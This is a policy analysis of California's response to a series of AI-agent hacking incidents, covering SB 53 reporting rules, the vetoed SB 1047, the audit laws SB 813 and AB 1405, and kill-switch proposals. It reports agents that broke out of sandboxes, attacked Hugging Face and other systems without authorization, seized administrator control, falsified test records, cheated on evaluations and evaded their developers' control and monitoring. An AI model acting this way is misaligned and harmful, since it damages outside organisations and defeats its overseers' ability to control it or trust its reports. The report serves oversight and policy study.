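On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He accused the two companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and warned that some of his colleagues believed AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he estimated the chance of it happening within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Kuang writes that the resignation "set off a panic".

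Hubinger's reply was probably more damaging than the resignation. Companies can dismiss a departing employee as disgruntled, but Hubinger publicly agreed with this one while still holding a senior safety job at Anthropic.

Anthropic disclosed the January break-in on 9 September and the biological cases on 10 September. By 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown, and several other industry leaders endorsed the idea. On 16 September Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, told reporters after briefing members of Congress that governments had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to put safeguards in place.

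Pressure from inside the industry had begun earlier. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in another letter that AI-enabled cyberattacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated".

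Newsom refers to this pressure in the twelfth recital, writing that the revelations had prompted people in the industry, "including company leaders", to ask for a slower pace and stricter regulation. If he is right, the hacks also influenced him indirectly, through the people they had alarmed. This is plausible for the August letter, which is about cyberattacks, but less certain for Coxon, who is quoted objecting to the race toward superintelligence and might well have resigned without the hacks.

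Two of the order's three paragraphs speed up laws that Newsom signed on 9 September, so he could not have issued them before then. He could have asked for the four recommendations in July or August, but did not. The timing seems to suggest that September's alarm, rather than the hacks themselves, moved him to act.

### Washington and 2028

Newsom blames the federal government in both the order and the press release. The order refers to "a failure of leadership by the President and Congressional leaders", and the release begins with "Donald Trump and Congress asleep at the wheel". The release also points out that no federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents. President Trump had called fears about AI a "hoax" and calls for a slowdown a "conspiracy".

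Federal inaction helps explain why a state acted on AI safety, and California was not alone. Curi counts more than 600 AI bills in 47 states, up 24 percent from the year before. Illinois had a bill requiring an outside party to report every year on whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, and a Massachusetts Senate bill would require independent evaluations of the models every four months. But the federal government had been inactive long before July, so its inaction does not explain why Newsom acted in September.

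Newsom's presidential ambitions explain more of the timing. Kamala Harris, another possible candidate, called for slower development of advanced AI in the same week, and Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker promoted his state's bill on the day Newsom signed the order. Curi thinks Newsom "wasn't going to sit this one out". In late November, Miller (2026) described him as preparing to run in 2028 in *Does Gavin Newsom have any regrets?*

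Newsom's ambition explains the tone of the press release better than it explains the contents of the order. He issued his first executive order on AI in 2023, convened a group of AI researchers in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025. He also vetoed stricter rules during that period, so his record shows a long interest in AI but not a consistent wish to regulate it.

The order also carried little political risk. OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the two audit laws, and Curi notes that leading developers were already working on ways to shut down their models. OpenAI had changed its position on the California bills only the week before. The hack may have made it harder for the company to oppose oversight, although Curi does not report OpenAI's reasons.

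Newsom might still have sped up the audit laws without the hacks, because Coxon's resignation, the biological cases and a crowded field of presidential candidates gave him enough reason to. But he would have had much less reason to ask for a new definition of critical safety incidents. Reviving a kill switch two years after his veto would also have been harder without a recent example of agents that their developer had failed to stop.

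## Why did California's AI safety law not cover the hacks?

SB 53 requires AI developers to report an incident to the state only if it injures or kills someone, causes a catastrophe, or involves a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows catastrophe has become more likely. Nobody was physically hurt in the hacks, and the known damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. The Hugging Face hack arguably met the deception test, but a state official told legislators in August that it fell short of the reporting threshold.

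### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

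A large frontier developer must:

- Publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including risks from models it uses only internally, and then follow it.
- Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, summarizing its risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played in them.
- Send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses.
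- Report critical safety incidents to the same office.
- Give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and refrain from punishing them for reporting serious dangers to the authorities.

Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The public cannot obtain the report through a records request, but the office must give the governor and the Legislature an anonymized summary each year from 2027.

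Under SB 53, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million if it fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. OpenAI could be liable if its handling of the tests broke its framework, even if it had no duty to report the hack. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty in court. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the penalty does not apply to them.

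### The definition applied to the Hugging Face hack

Much of the definition depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

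The agents at Hugging Face carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control, but the harm was far below the required scale. The table compares the hack with each of the four types of critical safety incident. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which together make up the model.

| Type of incident | Facts of the hack | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, resulting in death or bodily injury | No injuries | No |
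| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | Mostly the cost of cleaning up | No |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Agents outside their limits for days, but no injuries | No |
| A frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Some falsified records; effect on catastrophic risk disputed | Arguable |

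The injury requirement mattered most, because without it the loss-of-control category would almost certainly have included the Hugging Face hack. The Legislature added some of these limits late. A California Assembly analysis from September 2025 lists a recent amendment that reduced certain categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm". According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Newsom signed the bill only after its supporters had softened it to overcome industry opposition.

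Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York and Illinois use the same definition in their laws. They object that a government would hear about an incident with mass casualties anyway, so requiring a report provides little new information. The strongest reason for requiring reports is to learn about dangerous failures before anyone is hurt.

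### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

An incident falls under the deception category only if the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior. The incident must also have demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk.

In July, Arnold and Llerena found it arguable whether the hacks met the deception condition, because there was no public evidence that the agents had tried to hide anything. The evidence of deception became stronger in August, when METR reported the falsified records and OpenAI reported the attempt to plant a doctored test program.

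Falsifying records is clearly deceptive, but the agents were trying to fool a scoring program, and OpenAI could argue that a scorer is not one of the "controls or monitoring" the law protects. Escaping the sandbox did defeat a control, but exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deception. METR also found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. That may not matter legally, because the law refers to deception against the developer, which could include deceiving its software.

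The law's exception for evaluations applies only to the deception category, and only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym was not designed to find out whether agents would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company, so the exception probably does not apply. It would not cover OpenAI's training runs either, where most of the earlier warnings arose. Some reports described the exception as broader. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) described the reporting rules as limited to incidents outside an evaluation.

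Some exception makes sense, because a company that had to report a critical incident every time a model escaped as instructed in a test might run fewer of these tests. In one such test in April, described by KQED, a researcher asked an early Mythos model from Anthropic to escape its isolated environment and get a message out, and it did.

The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet. Arnold and Llerena argue that a hack with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of the mass casualties or enormous damage the law describes. They also note that most improvements to a model make it potentially more dangerous, so greater skill at hacking is not enough by itself to meet the condition.

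One could reasonably argue that the attack did show an increased risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of agents attacked a company for days without human direction, and hardly any considered alerting a person. Similar behavior directed at a hospital network or a power grid could be catastrophic. But the law does not specify what the risk must have increased from, so OpenAI could say that it already knew its models were capable of such attacks, or that its ordinary safeguards made them far less likely in public use.

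OpenAI probably did not have to report the hack, mainly because of this last condition. The company might still have reported it as a precaution, since a report is short and confidential. The larger problem is that a developer has to assess deception and catastrophic risk before it knows whether it must report, often while its investigation is incomplete. An outside expert might judge these questions differently, but would need the facts the report is supposed to provide.

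### What the state and OpenAI said

Two Assembly committees discussed the hacks at a hearing on 10 August (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services whether the state's SB 53 portal had received any reports. Snow replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on sharing information, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold".

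Snow did not explain which part of the definition the hack failed to meet. He acknowledged that the state knew about the summer's incidents because the companies had disclosed them voluntarily. His office had since briefed developers on their reporting duties and was still evaluating the thresholds. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their findings, so he may not have known about the falsified records.

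OpenAI was less definite about its legal position than the state was. John Lindsay, representing the company at the hearing, said he could not classify the incident legally until its investigation ended, and offered to follow up with the committee then. He said "loss of control" had both technical and legal meanings, and that one relevant factor was whether a model was still working toward the objective it had been given. In July, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED.

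Bauer-Kahan thought the law left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about cyberattacks. She overstated one threshold by suggesting that a loss of control had to threaten 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage, when a single injury is enough. But her main objection was sound, because the state would have received no report of these hacks if the companies had kept quiet. She also said the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more useful than anything SB 53 would have produced. That is likely true of the Hugging Face hack, because OpenAI's technical report was far more detailed than the short description the law requires.

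The Office of Emergency Services later told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant "to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is sensible for ordinary breaches, such as a criminal stealing an AI company's customer records, but it is a weak reason to exclude an attack carried out by the company's own models.

Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, defended SB 53 as "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates every year from 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. SB 53 gives no agency the power to rewrite the definition of a critical safety incident, so the Legislature would have to pass an amendment to change it.

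### Would the vetoed SB 1047 have covered the hack?

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. In July he told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face hack, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill".

The text of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) largely supports him, though it leaves some doubt. The bill would have made developers report any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm" in one of four ways:

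- A model acts autonomously in a way its user did not request.
- Someone steals, releases or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or the weights escape.
- Technical or administrative controls fail critically.
- Someone uses a model without authorization to cause a critical harm.

The hack fits two of these well. OpenAI had asked its agents to attack practice targets, but they attacked Hugging Face instead. They had also defeated the controls on their sandbox. The bill did not require injury or deception, and its definition of an incident had no exception for evaluations.

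The remaining difficulty is the risk of critical harm, which SB 1047 defined mainly as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and serious crimes by a largely unsupervised model. OpenAI could have argued that the hack did not demonstrably increase that risk, much as it could under SB 53. But that argument would have been harder to win under SB 1047, which had a lower financial threshold and did not require the increase to be "material", so Wiener is probably right.

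SB 1047 would have required developers to notify the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of an incident or having good reason to believe one had occurred. This deadline would have made little difference in the Hugging Face hack, because OpenAI linked its agents to it on 20 July and announced this publicly the next day.

SB 1047 could have made more of a difference two weeks earlier. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. The bill would have required OpenAI to report this by 8 July if it was a critical failure of controls that increased the risk of critical harm. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, so a report that day would probably have come too late to prevent the attack, but it would have left a record outside OpenAI that the company had known of a serious problem. The bill would also have required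 outside audits and a way to shut models down.

Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who opposed the bill in 2024, told Mission Local that they did not regret doing so. Khanna thinks the federal government should regulate AI instead.

### What paragraph 3(d) would change

To cover the summer's hacks, as Newsom asks in paragraph 3(d) of his order, the Legislature would have to drop the injury requirement for at least some losses of control. The order does not define "loss of control", and each obvious definition has a drawback.

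| Possible trigger for a report | What it would include | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A model breaks out of its sandbox | Hugging Face hack | Omits the break-ins at Irregular, where the connection was already open |
| A model exceeds the limits its developer set | Hugging Face hack | May excuse a developer that set no clear limits |
| A model stops pursuing the objective it was given | Possibly none of the hacks | Agents were mostly trying to pass their tests |
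| A model enters an outside system without authorization | Hugging Face hack and the Irregular break-ins | Omits the earlier takeover of OpenAI's own software service |
| A model gets around any technical control | Hugging Face hack and the early warnings at OpenAI | Includes a very large number of minor test failures |

The last two rows show the main dilemma. If developers had to report only break-ins at other organizations, the state would learn of a problem after someone had been harmed. If they had to report every control a model evaded, the state could miss the important reports among the trivial ones.

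Minor failures are common. Arnold and Llerena cite an earlier report in which METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. One model that was supposed to update a web application took a screenshot of a fake version instead. Developers run a very large number of these tests, and the Office of Emergency Services must review every incident report they submit, so a very broad definition of an incident could overwhelm its staff.

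Early warnings can also look trivial. In May, an OpenAI agent left a note about a missing file. Few people would have called it a critical safety incident, yet the agents' message boards grew out of such notes. A harder case is the unreleased model that OpenAI said on 20 July it had paused. KQED reported that the model had escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, but did not mention a victim.

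One solution is to require different reports for different failures. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice while the company is still containing an incident, with details to follow, and periodic or combined reports for less urgent events. California could require a prompt report whenever a model enters an outside system without authorization or takes administrator control of the developer's own systems. Lesser failures could go into the summaries that large developers already send the state every three months. These rules would have covered the break-ins described above and OpenAI's 5 July discovery, without requiring a separate report each time a model cheated on a test.

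The Legislature would also need to keep any exception for evaluations narrow. A general exception would exclude nearly all the summer's hacks, because they happened during tests. A narrower one could exempt a breakout only if the testers had asked for it and the model stayed within the systems they had authorized.

SB 53 might still not cover some models even if its definition of an incident were changed. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that one of the models in her company's incidents was not a frontier model. If that model also falls outside the law's definition of a frontier model, SB 53 would only encourage Anthropic to report what the model did.

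A wider definition of a reportable incident would have helped most where a company knew about a break-in and did not disclose it. Google did not disclose Gemini's break-ins for about seven weeks after learning of them, but a 15-day deadline would have required it to tell the state by about mid-August. The wider definition would have helped much less with the January break-in by Claude Opus 4.6, because the deadline runs from discovery and Anthropic did not discover that break-in until August. A broader duty to report could even discourage some companies from looking for break-ins, since a developer that monitors its tests poorly will have less to report.

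OpenAI proposed a remedy for this in a post on 21 August, saying SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) notes that this was a reversal, as the company had opposed the law before Newsom signed it. OpenAI wanted the law to make developers monitor their models during training and evaluation for serious misconduct, such as hacking or reading confidential data, and to set stricter security rules for the whole development process. Paragraph 3(d) contains neither request, although the Government Operations Agency may add proposals of its own.

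Monitoring costs money, and OpenAI can afford it more easily than most of its competitors. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said the extra rules could create a "moat" protecting established developers, though he accepted that they might also be necessary. OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that start-ups often could not absorb such costs. The Legislature could avoid much of this problem by limiting the monitoring duty to large frontier developers. The existing duty to report incidents also covers smaller frontier developers, so a broader definition of an incident would apply to them too unless the Legislature exempted them.

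## How did the incidents strengthen the case for independent audits?

Most of what the public learned about the summer's hacks came from the companies whose models carried them out. The companies decided what to investigate, when to publish and what to leave out. Their first accounts were often incomplete. OpenAI's July statement did not mention the earlier warnings, and Anthropic later withdrew its explanation of why its models had attacked. Google confirmed its case only after journalists found out about it.

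An independent audit would give the public and the state a source of information besides the AI companies. The fullest outside inquiry that summer, by METR and Redwood Research, showed how useful this can be, but OpenAI set the terms and could end the investigators' access at any time.

Legislators introduced both of California's audit bills in February 2025, before the hacks. The hacks strengthened the case for stricter audits that are mandatory and cover tests of unreleased models.

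### The terms of the inquiry at OpenAI

OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR says the formal scope started on 26 June, when agents first took administrator control of OpenAI's software service, but nearly all the records it read were from 7 July or later. The inquiry therefore left out the message boards that agents had used during training in May and the intrusion into OpenAI's own servers on 19 July.

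The two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behavior, reasoning and cooperation. OpenAI had asked for the one about whether the ExploitGym test had contributed to the problem. The agreement excluded several questions an auditor would normally ask: whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had gotten into its systems, how well it had investigated, and whether its planned fixes were adequate.

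METR also didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims, so the account of the missed warnings, the most damaging part of the story for OpenAI, rests on OpenAI's own word. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was acting as OpenAI's adviser.

The investigators originally had two days. For their first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI then gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some they already had. METR says it significantly expanded and revised its report as a result. Under the original plan, METR would have seen less than a quarter of the transcripts it eventually used.

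OpenAI used its right to edit the published report to remove some details of how it had trained and used the research prototype. It also limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' written reasoning, down from more than 100 in METR's private report to OpenAI. According to METR, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. METR made some changes to emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on the drafts.

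### What METR said about its own limits

METR disclosed weaknesses in its evidence. It estimates that it had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main message board. OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July, a day after agents gained enough control to alter them, although METR thinks it unlikely that the agents did so. Agents also falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, but all the cases METR found were small, obvious tests.

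METR also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading, had lied about what it found. METR says it is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can check by hand.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it depends on good relations with AI companies for access. It also knew that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. In a footnote, METR says these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. That influence is a strong argument for compulsory audits, because an investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

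Some readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* on the forum LessWrong were harsher about OpenAI. One complained that the company had demanded "extremely restrictive terms" and then taken "full credit for having an independent investigation". The comments also include a call for access like that of the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes, and for legislation to compel such access after sufficiently severe incidents.

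METR was grateful for the access and called the inquiry an excellent precedent. OpenAI gave the investigators far more than California law required. But the precedent depends on the company's consent, so it is of little use when a company has more to hide.

### METR's proposal for investigating incidents

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how such inquiries should work. METR wants AI companies to keep systematic logs of incidents in which agents act against human intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth to find the root cause. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly.

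The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that METR documented 44 incidents in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public information for the report. The incidents included agents breaking out of sandboxes, inventing results and hiding what they had done. Outsiders had therefore described the general problem two months before the Hugging Face hack.

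The inquiry at OpenAI gave METR much less than its proposal asks for.

| What METR's proposal asks for | What METR had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Use of all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research prototype |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers, in some depth |
| Searches of training data for similar behavior | Outside the agreed scope |
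| A judgment on whether the fixes address the cause | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months for a full inquiry | Six days on site |

The log may be the more valuable half of the proposal. Different OpenAI employees had each seen part of the problem before the hack. A log that an outsider regularly read would have made the pattern easier to see and cost much less than an investigation afterward.

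### What SB 813 and AB 1405 require

SB 813 requires organizations that apply for state recognition to explain their qualifications and the tests and methods they plan to use. The Government Operations Agency must consider whether an applicant can reach conclusions free of the audited company's control. Its rules for removing an organization must account for misleading reports and cybersecurity lapses, among other things. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

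The law, as reproduced by GovBuddy, allows an organization to accept payment from the company it assesses if the payment is at a reasonable market rate and does not depend on the result.

AB 1405 covers a wider group. Auditors on its register will have to follow recognized industry standards where they exist and keep records for 10 years, and they cannot evaluate their own work. The public will be able to report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which can remove the auditor from the register.

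According to the bill text on CalMatters, AB 1405 would also require auditors to report any deficiencies, whether the company followed its own safety rules, and what the audit could not cover, including gaps in access. METR voluntarily disclosed what it could not cover, and the bill would require less careful auditors to do the same.

The public would not have learned much more about the hacks under either law. Under AB 1405, auditors give their reports to the companies they audit and have no general duty to publish them or send them to the state. Under SB 813, verification organizations must report every year to the agency and the Legislature on their methods, funding and governance, but not on what they found at any company. They can redact these reports to protect trade secrets or security.

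### Did the hacks create the demand for audits?

The dates suggest that the incidents did not strengthen the case. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) and FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) show that legislators introduced both bills on the same day, almost 17 months before the attack on Hugging Face.

| Stage | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 21 February 2025 | 21 February 2025 |
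| Stalled in a Senate committee | 23 May 2025 | 29 August 2025 |
| Moved again | 5 January 2026 | After 28 July 2026 |
| Amended before the hack | March and May 2025; January, June and 2 July 2026 | 2025 |
| Amended after the hack | 13, 24 and 26 August 2026 | Between 28 July and 9 September 2026 |
| Signed | 9 September 2026 | 9 September 2026 |

SB 813 had passed the Senate in January 2026 and was moving through the Assembly when the agents escaped. On 1 July, a week before the escape, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) noted that California had considered several audit requirements but enacted none. It called this gap increasingly significant because industry and other governments were coming to support independent evaluation.

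Anthropic was one of the companies that had changed its mind. In 2024 it favored developing outside testing gradually. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the law to require a qualified third party to test the most powerful models for four risks, including loss of control. He compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

The hacks are more likely to have revived AB 1405. The bill stalled in August 2025, and LegiScan's *CA AB1405* (2025) still showed no later action on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility. It reached the governor within the next six weeks. But before anyone knew of the hack, the bill's supporters already expected it to move. The June version of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 became law, and on 22 June Deb (2026), writing for the philanthropic organization Omidyar Network, urged legislators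 to pass the two as companion bills.

The Legislature also weakened SB 813 after the hack. The June version would have created a seven-member state commission to write two sets of safety standards, a minimum and a more demanding one. The amendments of 24 August removed the commission and its standards, and stated that no company had to hire a verification organization. This suggests that the hack did not produce overwhelming pressure for audits.

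Support for SB 813 grew in the Senate, which passed it by 31 votes to 7 in January and approved the final version by 39 to 0 on 30 August. Public alarm may explain some of the increase, but so may the amendments, which had removed much of what senators might have opposed.

When Newsom signed SB 813, its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, traced the law to a recommendation by the governor's expert panel, which had finished its work in June 2025. In the same announcement from his office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, he also said people had learned "just this week" that AI agents posed real threats to humanity.

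The hacks probably helped the bills pass in their last weeks. They had a larger effect after Newsom signed the bills, since nine days later he shortened both laws' deadlines and asked whether audits should be compulsory.

### What the order's two audit proposals would add

Paragraph 3(a) of the order would make the largest change by requiring every large frontier developer to undergo the audits that are voluntary under SB 813.

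The value of paragraph 3(b), on verifying companies' safety documents, would depend on whether checkers also examined what companies did. Before July, OpenAI's safety framework might have seemed sensible to a checker who only read it, but one who compared it with what staff did might have asked why nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning in the company's most dangerous tests. AB 1405 would help because an audit report must cover whether a company follows its own safety rules, if these are within the audit's scope.

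The two proposals do not set the terms on which auditors would work, and the inquiry at OpenAI showed how much those terms matter. Anthropic's policy framework from June offers one model, which the Assembly committee quotes at length. Evaluators would see the unredacted version of a company's latest risk report, use its most capable models and receive reasonable answers to their questions. They would have to protect confidential information, but could otherwise publish their concerns, including concerns about how the company had treated them. METR had much less freedom to publish, because OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information.

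### What an auditor on site in July could have seen

An auditor with access to OpenAI's security reports would have had a good chance to intervene before the attack. Before OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, the auditor might have asked what the agents had been doing with their control of the software service, and whether that was connected to the 27 June alert. Looking into that connection would have led the auditor to the message board.

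An auditor who saw the problem might not have been able to prevent the restart, because neither paragraph 3(a) nor SB 813 gives auditors the power to stop a test. OpenAI could have listened to the objection and restarted anyway, but that would have been harder to defend afterwards, which might have deterred the company.

Once the tests had resumed, an auditor relying on OpenAI's alarms would have learned nothing until 19 July. There were too many ag
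records to read them all, but reading a random sample would probably have revealed the problem earlier. At least 533 agents had been on the message board for four hours or more when the attack began on 11 July. Even if OpenAI had launched 100,000 agents by then, a random sample of 500 records would have had about a 93 percent chance of including at least one of these. Agents on the board discussed cheating openly, so a reader or a monitoring program would probably have recognized the problem.

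An auditor who worked office hours would have had only two days to act, because the board appeared on a Wednesday evening, Universal Time, and the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers that Saturday.

Periodic audits would suit Anthropic's incidents better. Evidence of the January break-in by Claude Opus 4.6 was in the company's records for at least six months, so a quarterly review could have found it in the spring. Staff came across it while collecting material for METR, which makes it the clearest case from the summer of a hack being discovered because a company expected outside scrutiny.

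However, the auditor would have needed access to the right records as well as to the building. The break-in happened in an environment run by Irregular, so a narrow reading of "onsite in their labs" could exclude tests that contractors run for a developer.

Outsiders were already working with both companies before the hacks came to light. METR's *Updates* (2026) lists a three-week exercise, published in March, in which a staff member attacked some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. The January break-in stayed hidden because reviewing old test records was a separate task. METR also published a summary of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the same day agents took control of OpenAI's software service. Evaluating one model before release cannot replace inspecting everything else the developer is running.

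Outsiders can find problems that companies miss. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misaligned agents and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI had presented better monitoring as one of its main remedies for the hack.

### Expertise

The software industry mainly objects that California is certifying a profession that barely exists. In a letter of 25 August, the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, called SB 813 "premature". It pointed out that the bill did not require verification organizations to have minimum experience, accreditation or independently validated methods. The state's approval could therefore lend credibility to auditors of very uneven quality. According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce had made a similar argument against AB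 1405, warning that a register without clear standards would "breed distrust".

This is a serious objection. Legislative staff replied in 2025 that AI auditing firms already existed, largely because of a New York City law requiring audits of hiring software. But checking hiring software for bias is very different from finding out what hundreds of cooperating agents did inside a company's network. Few organizations have shown they can do that kind of investigation. METR can, but it needed an AI model to do most of the reading.

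The Alliance would prefer companies to use risk management programs and impact assessments, in which they examine the likely effects of their systems. These may be useful, but the companies would carry them out themselves, so the public would still depend on the companies' accounts, as it did last summer.

OpenAI is a member of the Alliance, though it later endorsed both bills.

### Independence

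An auditor that a company pays and can replace has a reason to be lenient. SB 813 forbids payment that depends on the findings, but it doesn't stop a company from switching to a more lenient auditor. The order doesn't specify who would choose the organization that a developer must host. If the state chose or rotated the auditors, companies would have less opportunity to pick lenient ones.

AB 1405 forbids auditors to look for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would have stopped them from taking one for 12 months afterwards. Under the final law, an auditor can apply the day after the audit ends. This is a weakness because AI companies employ many of the people with the right skills.

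Auditors can depend on a company even if it doesn't pay them. A news item republished by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office pointed out METR's use of free computing credit from OpenAI. SB 813 tells the agency to consider whether an organization has any "operational" dependence on the company it assesses. An auditor that needed the company's own model and computing power to read the evidence might have trouble meeting that test.

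### Secrecy

Auditors inside a lab would see trade secrets and unfixed security flaws, and anyone who wanted this information could attack the auditor instead of the lab. METR disclosed two security incidents in August. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and in the other, attackers probed its systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but a small organization is unlikely to defend itself as well as a large AI company.

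This is a good reason to have strict security rules for auditors and to keep some findings out of public reports, but a weaker reason to withhold findings from the state. SB 53 already lets developers send confidential incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, and an auditor could use a similar channel.

### Cost

The state would have to pay for some of the new system. In 2025 the Government Operations Agency estimated that the version of AB 1405 then before the Legislature would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Registration fees should cover part of this.

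Developers would pay more under a duty to host auditors. METR used about $67,000 of computing credit for each day on site. At that rate, 250 working days would cost nearly $17 million per developer, before salaries. This is probably a high estimate, because routine checks should need far less computing than reconstructing the Hugging Face hack did. Even $17 million would be only about 3 percent of annual revenue for a company just above SB 53's $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for OpenAI.

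## Would a kill switch have stopped the hacks?

A kill switch would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until a week after it ended. OpenAI could have prevented the attack by stopping its tests earlier and not restarting them. It interrupted them after an outage in early July but restarted them on 7 July. A switch would not have helped with Claude Opus 4.6's January break-in either, because Anthropic did not discover it until August.

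A kill switch is more useful once someone has noticed a problem. OpenAI needed ten days to find and shut down the last model in the research prototype's family, and in Anthropic's January case the command to end the test did not work.

### The "full shutdown" rule in SB 1047

California nearly required a kill switch in 2024. The Legislature passed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's AI safety bill, which would have required a developer to have the "capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training any model that used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer would have had to be able to stop the training, the model itself and every "derivative" of it, including exact copies, modified versions and copies combined with other software.

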